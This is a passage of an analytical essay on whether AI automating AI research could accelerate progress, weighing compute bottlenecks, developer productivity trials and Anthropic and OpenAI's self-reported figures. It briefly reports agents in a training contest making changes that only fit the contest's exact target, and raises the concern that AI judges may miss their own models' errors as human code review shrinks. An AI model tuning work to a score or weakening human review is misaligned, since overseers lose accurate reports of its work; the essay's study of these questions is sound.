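Readers of an early version raised other problems. The training figures cover only models whose compute outsiders have estimated. On those figures, OpenAI's research compute would have cost around $30 million, but the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. This wouldn't bias σ if the shortfall were the same proportion every year, but there is no particular reason to expect that. The method also assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of labour and compute at market prices. But in the early 2020s laboratories were hiring as fast as they could, and big customers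 may get discounts on chips that rental prices don't reflect. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and sites such as Glassdoor.

The gap between the two versions shows up in most of the checks that Whitfill and Wu ran. With DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, σ is 2.30 in the first version and −0.01 in the second. But a different way of calculating compute prices cuts the first version's estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, even though it crosses 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. The study usefully shows how much the estimate depends on the definition of "compute", but it is weak evidence about the value of σ.

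### Could researchers make do with fewer or smaller experiments?

Economists have better data on other industries, mainly manufacturing, and their estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15. One study of American factories implies −0.4. Applied to AI, that value would cap research at less than six times today's pace, however many AI researchers were working. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI research probably has a much higher ceiling, if it has one.

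Davidson points out that the ratio of labour to capital in studies estimating ρ varies only about twofold, whereas full automation could raise research labour many thousandfold. Studies of longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to 0, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson speculates that fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks, but some of the reorganising would itself require experiments.

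A stronger point is that factory studies measure the effect of adding workers rather than of improving them. In a small survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best. The median guess was a factor of six, which exceeds the table's ceiling of 5.7 for ρ = −0.4 even though it assumes no superhuman ability. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but anyone who accepts the low ceiling has to explain why the guesses are so far off.

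Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30, mostly for practical reasons. With unlimited thinking time, researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, compare that result with every earlier one and choose the next experiment more carefully. They could also test ideas on smaller models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If researchers could always do that, they could run a thousand small tests with the compute needed for one full-sized test.

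Predicting how a known method will perform at larger scale is easier than predicting which of two new methods will work better there. Small experiments can mislead when an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, as the Transformer's did. Choosing experiments better can also help only so much, because researchers develop much of their judgement from the results of earlier ones. An AI that only matches human researchers would start with no better judgement than theirs. The OpenAI figures that Naam cites aren't very encouraging either, since the number of experiments grew far more slowly than the use of AI.

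Some improvements barely need experiments on this scale. Better prompts and better software around a model can raise its performance without a training run, and Davidson notes that only one such method has to produce large enough gains. He also mentions fine-tuning, but it looks less promising as a low-compute method than it did in early 2025, because laboratories have since moved large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning.

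He uses history to argue against the idea that near-frontier experiments are the limit. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, and it hasn't. The weakness of this argument is that individual companies may not be running fewer of them. A company that spends half as much on experiments as on its final run can afford 500 tests at a thousandth of that run's size, whether the run costs $1 million or $100 million.

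A thought experiment supports Davidson's side. A rival with as many chips as OpenAI, but with researchers who think ten times more slowly, would surely fall well behind, so thinking speed still limits progress. It would be strange if extra speed stopped helping at exactly the human level. However, its benefits may shrink soon after that level, because companies keep buying chips and hiring people until neither is much scarcer than the other. Human laboratories would then be near the point where both inputs matter, and a laboratory that sped up only the thinking would soon be limited mainly by compute.

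Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. He thinks the difference within that range is minor in the early stages, which seems a little optimistic because, in the table, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research 32-fold if ρ is 0 but only 10-fold if ρ is −0.2. Even a tenfold speed-up would be extraordinary, though. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will at some point grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, a wide range that reflects how little is known about ρ.

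### What the return to software research allows for

Even without a ceiling, a laboratory run by AI researchers needs a return to research above 1 for progress to accelerate. In Forethought's earlier paper, Eth and Davidson estimate this return as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. The estimates they collected for particular fields are:

| Field | Doublings of software per doubling of research |
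| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8–2.4) |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs for SAT problems | 3.5 |

They give the most weight to image recognition, then adjust upwards because these figures leave out post-training and new capabilities. Their best guess is between 1 and 4. But that estimate draws on a period when compute was growing rapidly, so they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed hardware. This makes acceleration uncertain, whereas the original range comfortably supported it.

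The size of that reduction is a judgement, but it matches the formula in the Cobb–Douglas case with equal weights, where fixing experimental compute halves the return. If labour and experiments are complements, the return starts lower or keeps falling as labour outgrows the experiments, so even the lower range assumes fairly weak compute limits.

A newer paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), separates how much research AI can do per unit of compute (efficiency) from the share of research tasks it can do (capability). Both need a return above 1, and neither can make up for the other. A huge number of AI researchers would still have to wait for humans to do the tasks AI can't, and AI that could do nearly every task would spread its fixed compute too thinly. The paper estimates a return of 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, a smaller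 margin than in the earlier estimate. The 95% interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so its true return may be below 1.

In Tadepalli's simulations, self-sustaining acceleration occurs 49% of the time. Compute in this model only runs AI researchers, and the paper states that it doesn't cover a shortage of compute for experiments, so the 49% is better understood as the probability for a laboratory that always has enough compute for its experiments. Halving the efficiency return, as in the Cobb–Douglas case, would lower it to about 0.54, although the top of the interval would still be above 1.

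Software can improve a lot even when the return is below 1. Eth and Davidson work through a case with a return of 0.7, in which the first doubling of software takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the one before. Software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year, and progress slows substantially after that. Compute limits could therefore rule out self-sustaining acceleration but still allow a year of very fast progress.

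### Fixed chips and cheaper experiments

The constant-elasticity formula relates a laboratory's research output to its labour and compute in a single period. It leaves out how the resulting discoveries change those inputs afterwards. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes part of this feedback. In its simulation, AI labour grows in proportion to software quality, while compute for experiments stays constant.

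But better algorithms can also cut the compute that each experiment needs, so a constant number of chips can run more experiments. An alternative model therefore returns to Jones's equation and lets each discovery raise the productivity of both labour and experimental compute. Progress then accelerates if the combined gain outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the effective number of AI researchers and makes further proportional progress 1.5 times harder. Progress then speeds up only if research effort rises by more than a factor of 1.5. If the same chips can run no more experiments than before, and labour and experiments count equally in the Cobb–Douglas form, effort rises by a factor of 1.41 and progress slows. If the chips can run 1.4 times as many experiments, effort rises by a factor of 1.67 and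 progress speeds up. If labour and experiments are instead perfect complements, effort rises by a factor of only 1.4, the smaller of the two gains, and progress slows.

If research labour doubled and the same chips could run twice as many experiments, research effort would double whatever the value of ρ, because doubling both inputs in the formula always doubles the output. This holds whether labour and experiments are substitutes or complements, so estimating ρ might not settle the dispute. Davidson regards this as a serious problem for the compute objection.

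The reply is again that the relevant experiments are those near the frontier. A laboratory normally uses a gain in efficiency to train a better model with the same compute, not an equally good model with less. An experiment at one per cent of the size of the largest run then needs as much compute as before, so the laboratory can run no more of them on the same chips. It could keep experimenting on models of last year's quality, which do come to need less compute, but it would have to trust that the results carry over to its best model.

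Experiments probably also differ in how fast they get cheaper. Those that mostly involve running a model, such as generating data or letting an agent attempt tasks, should get cheaper at about the same rate as AI researchers, but pretraining experiments may not. If research labour and experiments are complements and get cheaper at different rates, the slower one limits the rate of progress. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have proposed experiments that bear on this, but nobody has yet published how fast the cost of a useful experiment is falling inside a frontier laboratory.

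## Trials and field studies of AI coding and research

The need to run experiments can only hold back research labour that a laboratory already has, and it's unclear how much labour AI adds. A developer with an AI tool may finish a task sooner, but colleagues have to check the code and the team has to build something with it. In research, someone also has to decide what a result means and what to try next. Most measurements of these steps come from outside AI laboratories, and they suggest that much of the gain in coding is lost in the later steps.

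### How much faster developers work

METR tested the AI tools of early 2025 in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own mature open-source projects. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long it took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers' own estimates of how much AI had helped them were about 40 percentage points too high.

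The tools have changed a lot since then, so the slowdown is mainly of historical interest. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the original group 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new group 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include zero.

The true gain was probably larger, because the trial lost some of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to agree to work without AI. When developers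 ran several agents at once, their time records became unreliable. METR calls the results very weak evidence of how large the speed-up is.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 about how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answers to three differently worded questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x (METR (2026)). The median estimate for speed was higher, at 3x. Value is the more relevant measure for the feedback loop, because a researcher who uses AI to build a data dashboard in an hour may have saved a week on something that wasn't worth a week of work.

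Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the developers' estimates were in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The median respondent also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown at that time, though in a different group of people.

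Other methods give only upper limits on the productivity gain. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that Claude Code sped up the work of seven METR technical staff by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they gave it. The true productivity gain is lower, because people choose tasks that suit the tool and wouldn't have done some of them by hand. This evidence is consistent with a twofold gain in value, but in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues that would still be too small for self-sustaining acceleration.

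### From written code to released software

When developers write code faster, their colleagues have more of it to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed code change that others can review before it is merged.) By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

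That figure includes everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change in other developers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46x gain at the April 2026 level of use. The gain was about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and grew with use. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate an effect that grows over time.

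The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. To handle the extra pull requests, the company expanded automated review from about 19% of them to about 84%. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

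So far, this doesn't seem to have caused obvious harm. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, although that measure misses many defects and any extra maintenance work in the long term. The review article *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites worse results from the analytics company Faros AI. In its data on 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output.

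He and colleagues regard their estimate as closer to an upper bound than an industry average, because the company had no limits on AI spending and a lot of new code. The estimate also measures output only as far as pull requests. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the gain through to released software. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and matches each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

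| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The largest drop comes between lines of code and commits, before anyone else has to look at the work. Some of it may be because AI writes longer code for the same job. This makes it hard to infer research progress from the amount of code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that because Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. His argument assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with it.

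The gain shrinks again between pull requests and releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that humans still do at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, which makes the two strong complements. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, that value would limit the gain from a single stage to about 26%, even with an unlimited supply of code. The number of new apps grew in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps did not increase.

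The 30% rise in releases could understate the growth in output, because developers can put more into each release instead of releasing more often. Some of the rise may also have causes other than AI, since the developers were compared with others from a year earlier and unrelated changes may have happened between the two years. But neither problem seems large enough to explain why commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%.

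### What carries over to AI research

AI research avoids some of these bottlenecks. Experimental code doesn't need customers and may never need a release. Much of it is also new, which seems to help. In a study by He and colleagues, the gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. The large shared systems that laboratories use for training are probably more like the older repositories.

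Review is likely to be a bottleneck in both settings. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests in AI developers' public code by the end of the study period. Humans reviewed these pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few very active contributors may be responsible for it. Laboratories' private code probably contains much more AI-written work.

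Research also involves a lot of work that isn't coding. Participants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR interviewed two of its most prolific contributors, who said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One had spent about 20 hours tinkering before finding the signal that led to one record. They could usually implement a successful idea quickly, in one case within ten minutes, so an agent that only wrote code faster would have saved them little time.

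Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters, cut training time in the small speedrun contest by 21%. Developers have since used it to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### How far agents get on a training task

METR (2026) used the speedrun to test whether agents could find the ideas themselves. It measured the budget at which an agent and a human would make equal progress, which it calls the expenditure horizon. The agent would make more progress than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

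METR first estimated the cost of human progress from the two interviews and from an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. A 1% reduction in training time took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This cost stayed surprisingly stable as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's model, a stable cost would mean that β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is close to zero. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

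METR then had six AI models try to improve on the record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for running the model and its experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 improved on the record by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, with expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300 respectively. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought an improvement of about 4%.

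The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked some of them, including GPT-5.5's new way of loading data, but described most of the work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some changes worked only because they fitted the contest's exact target, so they would not help on another model.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The higher end deserves some weight because METR's estimate leaves out the roughly 500 hours that one contributor had spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas in general.

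METR's setup may also have wasted money. Experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, because the agents had 32 chips available at all times. METR doubts that a cheaper setup would have improved the best result much. Human contributors mostly used a single chip and told METR that they were short of ideas, not compute. At this small scale, judgement about what to try seems to limit progress more than chips do. This could easily be different at a frontier laboratory, where a serious test costs far more.

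### Why cheap gains may run out

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. A second robot of the same height finds most of the low apples gone. Similarly, if one run of an agent can find $3,300 worth of improvements, a hundred runs would find much less than a hundred times that amount.

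Write h for the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach. The share that nobody has found yet is then

h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements it can reach. The first term covers the improvements that both can find, and the second covers those that only humans can find.

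Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents can reach only 30% of the improvements but find them ten times as fast per dollar as humans do (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 per $1,000). The first $2,000 finds 26% of all improvements if spent on agents and 18% if spent on humans. The next $2,000 finds only another 3.5% with agents, compared with 15% with humans. After $10,000, agents have found nearly all of the 30% they can reach, while humans have found 63%.

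A laboratory should therefore spend on agents first and switch to humans when the agents' returns drop below those of humans. This produces one jump in progress, after which humans continue at the same proportional rate as before. A better model can get further before its returns drop, which produces another jump. In the standard models of the feedback loop, by contrast, better AI permanently raises the rate of progress.

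Cunningham and Shetty don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration. It would happen if each generation of agents found enough improvements to extend the next generation's reach by more than its own reach had grown. That depends on how many improvements lie just out of reach. They suspect that there are fewer such improvements in pretraining, where tests are expensive, than in prompts and the software around a model.

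The speedrun results fit the model fairly well. Agents made quick gains and then slowed down, and newer models got further than older ones. The results may look worse because the starting record already included some work by agents, so some of the easy improvements were gone. Separately, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small training program for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that added up to an 11% improvement. Karpathy said the changes were real but not groundbreaking research.

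The model's estimates are still imprecise. Cunningham and Shetty put the value of what agents could find in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another. The model also leaves out two effects that would help agents. Human discoveries can create new easy improvements, such as tuning the settings of a new architecture, and people working with agents may achieve more than either would alone.

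### Agents on unpublished research questions

Much research, unlike contests such as the speedrun, has no single score to improve, and agents do worse at it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions graded the results.

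One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing its parameters. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, extra credits for experiments, and web access.

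The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed faults in rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the final papers misrepresented results. But the human researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the lack of new ideas and the unclear writing. One agent tried a few ways to detect the problem using the model's internal workings, failed, and concluded that no such method could work. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

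The agents gave up too early. The one working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both rejected their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, then spent the remaining days refining less interesting ones. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so more AI labour or chips wouldn't have helped much.

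To check whether the model or the surrounding software caused the failure, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, Codex. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving little to test the best one properly. It found more realistic data than the first agent but also produced nothing new.

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approaches. Some of the core researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

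The larger problem is that a laboratory doesn't have to leave an agent alone for six days. A researcher who checked in on the first afternoon could have told the agent to return to the idea it had just dropped, and the agent would have done the engineering for that idea too. The results are evidence against full automation of research, but they don't rule out a large speed-up when humans make the main decisions. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended questions. A laboratory could make a lot of progress by improving its results on measures it already has.

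### Friction, and whether better models remove it

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that improving existing measures will go that far. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he agrees that AI has become central to building AI and expects rapid progress for a year or more. But he thinks friction will keep the trend closer to linear than exponential. He expects more of the effort to go into repetition and waste as laboratories add agents and compute.

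The research that agents can automate is too narrow, which is one source of friction. An agent can lower a model's prediction error, but that doesn't necessarily make the model more useful to people. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which takes a different skill from optimising one number. He also thinks that AI systems get harder to improve as they become more complex.

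The maintainer's verdict on the speedrun agents supports Lambert, since many of their changes improved the score but taught little about training other models. The papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned also support him. But both results come from particular models, and better models may not have the same weaknesses. Opus 4.1 achieved nothing on the speedrun, while Opus 4.8 achieved 1.5%. Demirer and colleagues say that the bottleneck in software could ease if AI writes code that needs less review or takes over more of the later stages. The company that He and colleagues studied had already handed much of its reviewing to AI.

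Cost probably wouldn't hold this back for long. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at the edge of their abilities for about 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as tasks have grown longer. But this estimate covers only the AI's own work, and most of the money in the speedrun went on experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could also help train agents to have better judgement, because the reviewers noticed flaws that the agents failed to fix. They can't say how reliable the reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

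Lambert is right about the overall trend only if friction grows about as fast as the models improve. He gives reasons to expect friction to grow but doesn't measure how fast. Even if better models remove the friction, the feedback loop view holds only if AI's own research, and not just larger training runs, helped produce those models.

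## What Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own work

Only the laboratories can see how much AI contributed to their latest models, so outsiders depend heavily on what the companies publish. Anthropic released its first large set of figures in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* on 6 September. Later that month, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much research Claude leads.

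| What it measures | Company | Figure | How the company measured it | Who or what judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activity | Anthropic | Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Share of lines merged to production that can be traced to Claude | Automatic count |
| Activity | Anthropic | 8 times as much code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Lines merged per engineer per day | Automatic count |
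| Activity | OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in August 2026 | Total running time of agents, in 8-hour days | Automatic count |
| Opinion | Anthropic | 4 times the output with Mythos Preview (median) | Poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, compared with having no AI | The staff themselves |
| Task performance | Anthropic | Speed-up of training code rose from about 3x to about 52x | Claude rewrites code that trains a small model | A clock, plus fixed correctness checks |
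| Task performance | Anthropic | Claude's next research step beat the human's 51% of the time, later 64% | 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour | Another Claude that saw how the session ended |
| Task performance | Anthropic | Success on open-ended coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% | Sessions that succeeded without corrections | Claude |
| Delegation | Anthropic | Claude led 26% of AI research and development in August 2026, under 1% in February | Work records, rated on a six-level scale | Anthropic's own models |
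| Delegation | OpenAI | An "automated research intern" by September 2026 | OpenAI's measurements of agents on well-defined research tasks | OpenAI |
| Delegation | OpenAI | Share of research compute used for coding inference rose 100-fold in six months | Share of the company's own research compute | OpenAI |

These figures cover the earlier steps in the feedback loop. None of them measures algorithmic efficiency or how much sooner a model arrived because of AI.

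### Counts of code and agents

Claude probably writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude writes and the lines not attributed to Claude include auto-generated code. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

The eightfold rise in code per engineer also suggests that Claude's share is higher than 80%. If engineers still wrote as much code as in 2024, Claude's share would be 87.5%. At 80%, the code Claude didn't write would be 1.6 times what engineers merged in 2024, which is odd when some staff say they have stopped writing code. A more precise share wouldn't help much, though, because Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

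OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also says that AI writes 80% of his company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that Codex produces 99.8% of the output tokens generated inside the company. Agents plan, write and retry for hours, so they would produce most of the tokens even if their work were mediocre.

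In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using over $600 of inference a day, and the top tenth over $7,000. These figures are based on the prices customers pay, not on what the agents cost OpenAI. The company counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Total agent running time did not exceed human working time until June. Running time doesn't measure how much research gets done, since two agents that try the same failed fix both add to the total.

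The number of experiments is more direct evidence of whether AI-assisted research speeds up progress. In August 2026, experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level since the company began tracking them in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute also grew a lot over that period, so more compute, rather than AI assistance, could explain the rise.

OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. This is more modest evidence, but it may be more convincing. Agents seem to have removed a source of delay, though OpenAI doesn't estimate how much time this saved.

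### The survey and the tests

Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's survey in their calibration. Anthropic asked staff to compare their output with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording sensibly excludes work that people took on only because AI made it easy. Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR had already raised the difficulty of getting calibrated answers from such surveys in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

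The training-code test has the most objective scoring. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. The results are good evidence that Claude has become much better at optimising code, but weak evidence about the speed of real training runs, because the speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contains. Anthropic also warns against treating the results as a measure of how much faster real training runs have become.

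Choosing the next research step requires more judgement, and the figures for it are weaker. Anthropic searched real sessions for moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

Since Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. On another 127 moments, when the human's next move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If all research consisted of these two kinds of moment, Claude's choice would be better more often than not only if humans chose badly at more than two thirds of them. The sample is also small. If the two models' results were independent, the 95% interval for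 the 13-point improvement would run from about 1 point to 25, though it is probably narrower because both models faced the same moments.

Anthropic also let a team of AI agents run a whole research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two humans closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, a problem with small experiments that compute sceptics worry about.

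Most of these judgements come from AI. Anthropic uses Claude to judge whether Claude sessions succeeded, and OpenAI uses an agent to classify its agents' work. An AI judge can grade far more sessions than people could read, but it may miss the same mistakes as the model it is judging.

### How much work the companies delegate

Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "collaborates" (AL3) when it does large chunks of work under close direction, and "leads" (AL4) when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. More than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL3 or above in August. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

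Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages. Such records show who did what, but not how long the work would have taken without Claude, so the index can't be converted directly into research uplift. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that part instantly, the speed-up from that part alone would be at most 1.35x, by Amdahl's law. Claude also helps with much of the other 74%, which would add to the gain.

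OpenAI defines its research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The word "intern" is fair because, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the tokens the agents produce. People at OpenAI still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

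The hundredfold rise in coding inference may be the strongest evidence in the table, depending on where the share started. It must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. It could have risen from 0.1% to 10%, or from 0.5% to 50%. The difference matters a great deal because, in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, a laboratory at the threshold might have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers.

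### What a single step and a loop would look like

The contrarian commentator took the step in Anthropic's charts as a sign of a single larger model, arguing that a feedback loop should produce a smooth exponential curve. But steady growth in training compute could also produce an exponential curve, even if AI contributed nothing to research.

Progress after a jump is the better test of whether AI is speeding up research. If the jump came only from a larger model, progress should return to its earlier rate, but if that model also made research faster, the next jump should come sooner or be bigger than the growth in compute would explain.

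This takes time to see because people adopt a new model gradually. In the invented example below, a new model makes each person who uses it four times as productive, and a quarter of the staff switch to it each month. The other column shows a loop in which output grows 41% every month.

| Months after the model arrives | One larger model | Compounding loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
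| 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

For the first four months, the columns differ by no more than about 25%, which ordinary changes in workload could easily hide. Averaging over a quarter makes the columns even harder to tell apart in those months. By the sixth month, the loop has reached twice the level of the single step.

Having few models causes a similar problem. Measuring a rate of improvement takes two models, and seeing whether the rate has changed takes three. With exactly three, there is no additional data to check whether the change was a fluke.

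Several of the companies' measures also have a ceiling. Success on open-ended tasks rose from 26% to 76% in six months, so the ratio of successes to failures rose about ninefold, from 0.35 to 3.2. Another ninefold rise over the next six months would bring the success rate to 96.6%. If progress doubled in speed, the ratio would rise ninefold twice in that time, and the success rate would reach 99.6%. The two results would be only three percentage points apart, and either would look like a plateau on the chart.

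### Checking the published series

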